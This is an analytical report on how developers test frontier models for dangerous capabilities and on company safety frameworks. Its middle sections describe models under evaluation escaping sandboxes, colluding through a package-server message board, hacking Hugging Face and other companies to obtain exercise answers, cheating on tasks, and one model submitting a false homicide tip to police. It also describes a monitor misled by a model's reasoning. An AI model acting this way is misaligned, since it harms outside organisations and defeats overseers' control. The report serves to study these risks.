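With the weights in hand, a user can retrain a model until it stops refusing. Researchers at FAR.AI estimated how much that would add. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested models from two open-weight families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, before and after removing their safeguards. They needed a measure that was high only if a model both knew dangerous facts and was willing to share them, so they multiplied two scores:

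effective dangerous capability = accuracy on test questions × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

A model's effective dangerous capability is its accuracy on the test questions multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is how much this figure rises when the safeguards are removed. Suppose a large model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05, or 0.035. If retraining raises compliance to 90% and leaves its knowledge intact, the figure becomes 0.63, and the safety gap is about 0.60. At the same compliance rates, the gap is proportional to accuracy, so a small model with 35% accuracy would have a gap of only about 0.30.

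The real models followed this pattern, and the gap was wider in larger models. They ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. In one experiment, the researchers removed the safeguards by retraining a model on 51 examples. Such retraining takes a small fraction of the work of building the model, so a low compliance rate at release is weak evidence of what users will be able to get from an open-weight model.

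The absolute numbers are less informative than the trend. Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions and compliance with separate open-ended questions, because they knew of no benchmark of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. A model could do well on the multiple-choice questions and still give useless advice on the open-ended ones. A model that knew nothing but always complied would score 0.25, because random guessing on four-option questions is right 25% of the time.

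OpenAI tried a more demanding version of this test before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They removed its refusals and also rewarded it for success on biology tasks with web browsing and on hacking exercises.

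Even then, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both subjects. It was slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology, but not by enough to change what was available to the public. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The test matches the product well because it gave the model roughly what a skilled, well-funded user could give it with the training methods of the time. But when each new model is compared with those already available, a long series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could add up to a large increase that no single comparison would show.

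Removing dangerous material from the training data might make open-weight models harder to misuse, because anyone retraining them would have to teach them the missing knowledge. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well in protein models and did little damage to their other abilities, but that fine-tuning could still undo it.

If a closed model's weights were stolen, it would be in the same position as an open model. Using their illustrative thresholds, Bowen and colleagues judged that o1 appeared safe to offer through a controlled API, provided that OpenAI kept the weights secure.

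### A similar model from someone else

A capability can also spread without any change to the model that first showed it, as other models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on the same hacking tests. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Those models had come out four and seven months earlier, respectively. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

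Safeguards barely slowed AISI's testing of the open models. Cost wasn't much of an obstacle either. A simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it didn't get as far.

If the lag holds, a worrying hacking score from a closed model also suggests that within about half a year, anyone may be able to download a model with similar skills and no effective safeguards, whatever the first developer decides about its own product. This weakens the case for restricting a capability indefinitely, since the restriction prevents less and less harm, but makes it more important to use the intervening months well. AISI calls this period an adaptation buffer, during which defenders can repair their systems before attackers have the same tools.

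The forecast is uncertain in both directions. The true lag may be shorter, because AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities. But open models may take longer to match the newest closed models. AISI's comparison ended with closed models from February 2026, and in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability AISI had recorded. A later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models.

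### What the record leaves out

The cases so far show that capabilities can reach users after release, but they don't show how often a worrying test result leads to harm. A case that ends in a break-in is much more likely to become public than one that causes no harm.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose developers see 100 worrying results and 10 of them lead to harm. If 80% of the harmful cases become public but only 5% of the others do, the public record will contain eight harmful cases and four or five harmless ones. Anyone who estimated the chance of harm from that record alone would get about 64%, when it is really 10%.

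Some warning signs have come to little. Self-replication scores rose more than twelvefold in about two years, but as of late 2025 AISI knew of no model that had spontaneously attempted to self-replicate. Retraining didn't turn gpt-oss into a High-capability model. Astra didn't attack the honeypot even when given much longer to work.

The evidence from biology is more mixed. By 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on AISI's troubleshooting questions, but a trial by Hong and colleagues, using models from that year, found no significant improvement in whether novices completed laboratory work. AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more did better. The link between heavier use and better results doesn't prove that the model helped, because more motivated or able novices may have both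 used it more and done better work.

The record could also understate the danger. Anthropic was able to catch the espionage group because the attackers were using Anthropic's servers. Nobody can monitor people running GLM-5.2 on their own machines in the same way. Companies may not publish every misuse they find, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

A signal from 2023 has had three years to turn into harm, while dots have been available for about two months. If both count as harmless so far, the average will make recent signals look safer than they are. A fair count would follow every signal for the same period, say one year, and leave out those that haven't been followed that long.

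Even a complete list would need careful reading, because developers act on warning signs. When safeguards prevent harm, the warning can look exactly like a false alarm, as with ChatGPT agent. Telling the two apart would require comparing similar warning signs that developers responded to differently. Companies rarely provide such a comparison deliberately, though differences between their policies might offer a rough one.

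AISI's jailbreak record is the closest thing to a base rate, though only for access to a capability. It covers every system the institute tested, but AISI doesn't say how many of the more than 30 models it has studied had their safeguards tested. If it was 10, a perfect record would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If it was 30, the lower limit would be 90%. Both limits treat the tested systems as a random sample, which they aren't, and apply to skilled teams with privileged access. Four private companies failed to find a serious jailbreak in Astra, which suggests that the rate may be lower for the newest systems.

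There is no usable base rate for harm, because no public source lists the dangerous-capability signals developers have seen, what they did about each one and what happened afterwards. A developer can use the record of past releases to judge who could reach a tested capability and how soon. But it has to estimate the chance of harm separately for each threat, based on who would want the capability, what else they would need and how much damage they could do.

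## Harm done by models during testing

The espionage group needed access to Claude Code before it could attack anyone. In 2026, models that developers were still testing also broke into other organizations' computers, without a human attacker. Those organizations had no part in the tests, and most didn't notice the break-ins at the time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

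The tested configuration differed greatly from anything OpenAI sells. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests and given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than customers can get. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could use an internal server that supplied software packages.

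The trouble began two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in ordinary training couldn't find a file it needed for its task. It left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

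On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. An alert the next day led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI then discovered the break-in, rebuilt the server without the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents were back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

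The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their exercises. Between July 11 and July 13, they used leaked login credentials and flaws in the company's systems to run their own code on 41 of its production servers. They obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI (2026) found that they also used four accounts on other services.

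Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, which set off an alert. By July 20 OpenAI had worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it said so publicly a day later. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident separately. About 1,200 agents cooperated through the message board, and 700 of them worked on the attack, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

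OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with more time to reason were more likely to join in. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it obtained the hidden original, copied it and received full credit.

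The combination may be less rare than OpenAI suggests. The agent that left the first note also had an impossible task, because OpenAI had unintentionally made the file unavailable. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to ensure every task can be solved as intended when there are so many training tasks. It also concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. Two weeks passed between the decision to let the evaluation continue and the first code run on Hugging Face's servers.

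### What the production safeguards would have done

On September 1, OpenAI said it believed that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. The technical report, from the week before, makes the slightly weaker claim that they would have detected it as unsafe. OpenAI had tested several of these safeguards after the incident. Its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and scaffold from Codex cut attacks on out-of-bounds systems to less than 1% of the original rate. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

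This is fairly good evidence that an ordinary customer wouldn't have set off the same attack. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards would have stopped these agents, because flagging actions in an old transcript doesn't show what the agents would have tried next.

OpenAI also couldn't have left the classifiers on during the test, because they would have blocked the exercises it was trying to measure. A developer measuring a model's full hacking ability needs protections that don't interfere with the hacking, such as isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that before the incident, the company monitored models' reasoning mainly in internal products and its largest training runs, not in every run that used tools. The expanded monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI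 says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In August the company found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

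All four incidents happened in exercises built by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine, but didn't say which systems were off limits. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. They ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's public products have.

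| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognized that the company was real, but kept going |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
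| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realized that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behavior matches its developers' intentions. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation.

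On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and given it clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when there were clues that the attack was unauthorized. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

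Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the open internet connection and to two faults in the models. It calls the first biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The second is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

By comparison, nothing was misconfigured when AISI tested Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as it normally did then. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A false statement about internet access therefore can't fully explain this kind of behavior.

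### Police tips and other real websites

A month after its September assessment, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases that required much less skill. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one from July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form. It said that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect.

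Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

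In other cases Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on an outside server, or bypassed a restriction to get data that required payment. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact as minimal and the behavior as significantly less severe than in the hacking incidents. Even so, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such actions.

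Other developers have had similar incidents. In August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during tests.

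The list of known cases is probably incomplete. Two of the organizations affected by Anthropic's models had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed the January incident.

### Is this only a problem of isolation?

Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argued that the OpenAI case was mainly about containment and that long-established security practices still determine how such cases end. Anthropic also believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. On this view, developers should fix their test environments, and the incidents provide little evidence about products with safeguards and users who aren't asking for a cyberattack.

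Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its production models in it. None attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The tendency to attack seems to depend heavily on how a developer trained the model, so an incident with one research model is a poor guide to how another company's product, or even the same company's, will behave.

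How well isolation works depends on the model being tested. The Claude models got out through an opening that already existed, while OpenAI's agents had to break out, and broke out again within two days of a repair. A test environment that contained one model may fail to contain the next. A high score in hacking is therefore a reason to strengthen the environment before running more tests, whatever the company later decides about the product.

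The same faults also appeared outside hacking exercises, when no one had told the models to attack. Anthropic simulated the kinds of jobs customers give coding agents every day, in software engineering, data work and system operations, and recorded how often a model tried to get out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was supposed to work in. Mythos 5 did so in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates come from simulations, so they may not match behavior in real work.

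For some customers, the test configuration is also close to the product. Approved security specialists can use Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and they may well run practice attacks like the ones in the tests. Other protections may not help them much. Claude Code has an automatic check that blocks dangerous actions, and Anthropic found that it would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the check may have stopped so few of the research model's actions because they looked like a normal hacking exercise, which the check is supposed to allow.

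The objection therefore mostly holds for the general public but is much weaker for customers who use agents for security work. Anthropic's usual testing before release hadn't shown that the problem was this severe. OpenAI built its honeypot test only after the Hugging Face attack. At both companies, accidents during testing revealed a tendency that the planned tests had missed.

### Internal use is a deployment

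When a company says that a dangerous configuration isn't in its product, it addresses the risk from customers, but the risk to Hugging Face came from OpenAI's research. Like products, research models have users, tools and protections. Their users are the company's own staff and automated test runs, and their protections are often weaker. They may also be newer than the product's models, with larger budgets and access to the company's own systems.

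Both companies now accept much of this. OpenAI says the danger of a model taking unauthorized actions applies to internal development as well as release, and it paused some training for two weeks after the attack. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be unlikely in outside use compared with internal use. The report also covers a review done before a model is deployed internally.

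The company behind the hypothetical assistant might reasonably use the skilled user's 50% when deciding what to release to customers. But for its own laboratory it should use the developer's 64%, which is above the danger threshold. That configuration is already running there, so there is no elicitation gap or assembly delay to allow for. The company needs stronger protection for its tests now, even if it concludes that the product is safe to sell.

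Monitoring can provide some of that protection, but it can also fail. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software-package incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. OpenAI's expanded system also examines models' reasoning, along with their actions and internal activity, so it may need testing for the same weakness.

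Better models will make these protections harder to maintain. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In September, it added that developers must be willing to slow down when their protections aren't sufficient, during training and testing as well as after release. Anthropic says alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, which is one reason it supports pacing the development of the most advanced models in a coordinated, verifiable way.

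A model can be dangerous during testing even if its developer decides not to release it. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Keeping such a model internal prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't protect outsiders if it gets out during a test. The risk to outsiders could grow if a company relaxes its other protections because it doesn't plan to release the model.

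## What companies have promised and what the law requires

A company's own safety framework largely determines whether it must guard against a model it never plans to release. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily and could change them at will. European and Californian laws have since made some of those promises legal duties.

METR's December 2025 survey lists full elicitation among the elements these policies share. The policies differ more on what to do with the results. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

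| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which configuration counts | Top settings, almost no refusals, the best available scaffolds, and whatever access attackers will have | No fixed rule; the company argues its case, including for stolen weights | The model with scaffolds and other additions that later systems will probably have |
| What triggers action | A judgement based on all the evidence that the model has reached a threshold | Capability thresholds, with no fixed tests for when a model reaches them | An alert threshold below the critical level |
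| Margin | None stated | No fixed size | The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level |
| What prompts a retest | A new frontier model, or a significant change in how people can use an old one | Regular Risk Reports, with updates in between | Regular testing, or an exceptional jump in ability |
| Internal use | Covered for some models and risks | Covered for some unreleased models | Covered for large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |

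### OpenAI's test configuration

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Under the 2025 version, tests should approximate the full capability that the attackers OpenAI worries about could get from the model it plans to release. Testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, even if they have to train one specially. They also match the test to the access attackers will have, so if OpenAI plans to release the weights, they should fine-tune the model as someone who downloaded it could.

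This is access-matched testing that assumes a skilled attacker. Under this rule, OpenAI couldn't dismiss a high score on the grounds that the product refuses such requests or has a simpler scaffold. For the invented assistant, the 50% score would clearly count. It is less clear whether the 64% score would. Most of the developer's additions go beyond what customers can access, but the in-house scaffold may well be the best one available, and the framework doesn't specify to whom a scaffold must be available.

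The threshold definitions settle some cases. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by using tools to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. The Critical threshold in biology also accounts for equipment that someone could connect to the model. A product that ships without those tools can therefore still contain a Critical model. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity based on what it could do "with the right tools and access".

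OpenAI doesn't decide whether a model has reached a threshold from test scores alone. It sets a score for each automated test in advance, and a model that reaches that score may have crossed the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can recommend safeguards, conclude that the model is below the threshold, or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies. It tries to keep its recommendations targeted and to limit disruption. OpenAI's top leadership makes the final decision.

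The 2025 text doesn't specify how sure the group must be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the same standard to Astra in August. Under that standard, doubts about elicitation are a reason for more caution, because the company acts as though testers missed an ability when they can't tell whether they did.

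OpenAI has also started preparing for new models before it has test results for them. Its models' success rate in capture-the-flag contests, a type of hacking exercise, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* says the company responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity.

### Criticism of the missing margin

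In its 2025 framework, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability and promises to account for the uncertainty, but it doesn't commit to a margin of any size. The blog ailabwatch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the whole point of these tests is to find an upper bound. A developer could estimate one by adding a conservative allowance for what better elicitation would achieve.

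According to the blog, such a buffer is also better than requiring OpenAI to finish every test before launch, because OpenAI has rushed tests in the past to avoid delaying a release, and a rushed test can miss more than a late one. This argument works for a model that runs only on OpenAI's servers, but not for one with open weights.

The thresholds are vague. To reach High in biology, a model must give novices "meaningful" help, but as ailabwatch points out, that could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is reassuring only if doubling novices' odds of success wouldn't count as meaningful.

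Companies may also fail to follow their own policies. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said it would test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. According to ailabwatch, it ignored that commitment. The 2025 version mentions fine-tuning only as an example of how to test a model that attackers will be able to fine-tune themselves. OpenAI did follow this newer rule before it released gpt-oss.

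### When OpenAI must test again

A significant change in how people can use an existing model requires a new assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are letting users fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. An always-on agent could easily count as such a change. OpenAI reused Astra's biology rating for dots, which fits this rule only if the company judged that the earlier results were still valid despite the longer runs and additional tools.

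OpenAI's commitment is less definite when outsiders make the change. It says it watches for better elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests as needed. If an outside developer published a much better scaffold, OpenAI would have to notice it and decide it mattered before reassessing its tests.

### Internal use and the planned revision

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets different rules for internal use depending on the danger. Before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model causing harm on its own. For a model with High biological ability, OpenAI must protect the weights during development, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before an outside release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt the model's development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate, even if it doesn't plan to release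 the model.

These rules were a poor fit for the research model that attacked Hugging Face, which was never a candidate for release. The framework covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. It also covers unfinished models if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk, but that provision gives no protection when the forecast is too low. OpenAI wasn't monitoring this model, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what it could do.

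On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment and intended to involve outside organizations. It had already required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

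In September OpenAI added guidelines for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal to work toward. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes several internal checks in the guidelines. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report. Each senior leader who reviews the argument can veto the run, and training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

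The veto is stronger than anything in the 2025 framework, under which the advisory group only makes recommendations. But the reviewers are OpenAI's own executives, and the company expects to change these early guidelines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December, so the April 2025 thresholds remain in place.

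Accounts also differ on who at OpenAI does this work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a more precise rule. It required new tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Anthropic also had to test every three months, to catch progress in fine-tuning and other techniques. The tests had to include a buffer, so that they would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

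Suppose a model trained with 100 units of effective compute doesn't reach the test's warning threshold. If the test works as intended, the dangerous level is above 600 units. The company tests again at 400 units, before the model can become dangerous, which leaves some room to continue training while it studies the results.

A year later, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It couldn't predict such distances with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. In some tests, it had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

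Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late because staff were still improving how they elicited the model's capabilities. It considered the risk from this and its other lapses minimal, and responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. This reduced the pressure to rush but also doubled the time in which a better scaffold or training method could appear without a new test.

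Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, relied less on a numerical buffer. Anthropic had to assume that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights, so it had to test the model without safety training that could hide an ability. It also had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Staff would then informally forecast how far scores might rise with further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

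### The precaution taken with Claude Opus 4

These rules were still in force, in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), when the company released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and none of its models had yet needed more than ASL-2. A model met one threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

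Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold. But the model's knowledge of the subject had improved enough that the company could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It activated the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. These included stronger security against theft of the weights and classifiers that block answers on a narrow range of dangerous subjects. Anthropic argued that acting early would let it test and refine the protections before it was sure it needed them.

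Eight days before the release, Anthropic had lowered the security standard that these protections had to meet. Under the earlier text, ASL-3 security did not have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it shows that the company can act early and still provide less protection than it first promised.

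In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below another threshold, the ability to automate AI research. It acknowledged that such conclusions were becoming harder to reach and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its policy required an analysis of sabotage risk or similar only for models above the threshold, but Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, in effect keeping a margin that it didn't quantify.

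### From fixed rules to written arguments

Later that month Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. In earlier versions, the company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

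Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet. A later revision clarified that Anthropic can still pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate, though the policy doesn't require it to.

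OpenAI's 2025 framework makes a more limited allowance for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and is still the current version, according to a list Anthropic (2026) updated on December 2. It sets capability thresholds but no fixed tests for whether a model has reached them. Anthropic says it can't yet specify such tests in much detail in advance. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't cause a particular kind of harm.

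Under these recommendations, a developer must consider a wider range of configurations as the danger grows. For a model that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, the argument has to cover individuals and small teams who use the product or steal the weights. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to make new ones, it also has to cover well-funded groups that might retrain stolen weights. Anthropic has in mind a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would have to do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists.

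The companies also measure a model's contribution against different baselines. In biology, OpenAI compares the help a High model gives with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A later baseline makes the same model appear to add less, because that baseline already includes some help from AI.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that have at least a moderate ability to act covertly on their own. Anthropic expects systems used inside AI companies to meet this description first. The same weights could meet the threshold in an agent that helps train the next model but not in a public chatbot.

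Anthropic's Risk Reports are the main public record of these arguments. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to publish one every three to six months. Each report should explain how a model's abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, and whether the benefits justify the risks. The August 2026 edition covers an unreleased model, Model 2. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the model is more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff use it heavily to write software and automate engineering.

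SC Media also reports that Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that models might tamper with an organization's systems or decisions. The company cited the recent incidents in which its models attacked outside systems during tests. Behavior in a configuration that no customer has can therefore change Anthropic's published assessment, even if no score crosses a threshold.

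Critics disagree about whether the rewrite was an improvement. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI says it thinks the reports will make Anthropic more transparent, although they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep. The blogger thezvi is harsher, and argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

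Anthropic has partly addressed the concern about self-reporting. Its policy provides for reviews by independent experts. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request these reviews and has had to approve the reviewers. A written argument can also explain how a test differed from the product, which a single score can't do, but it gives a company more room to explain away an unwelcome result. Under the old policy, an outsider could at least ask whether Anthropic had tested on time and whether it had shown that the model was below the threshold.

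### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. The company runs early-warning tests for these levels and sets each test's alert threshold so that an alert means the model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

Google DeepMind adds scaffolds and other tools when it tests a model, because it wants to measure the systems people are likely to build with the model as well as the model itself. If progress speeds up, it can test more often or change the alert threshold. An alert does not mean the model has reached the critical level.

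Gemini 2.5 Pro set off one of these alerts in 2025. Google DeepMind concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical level for hacking, but that a revised version might within a few months. It sped up its work on safeguards in response. The alert let the company act on the result without treating the product as already dangerous.

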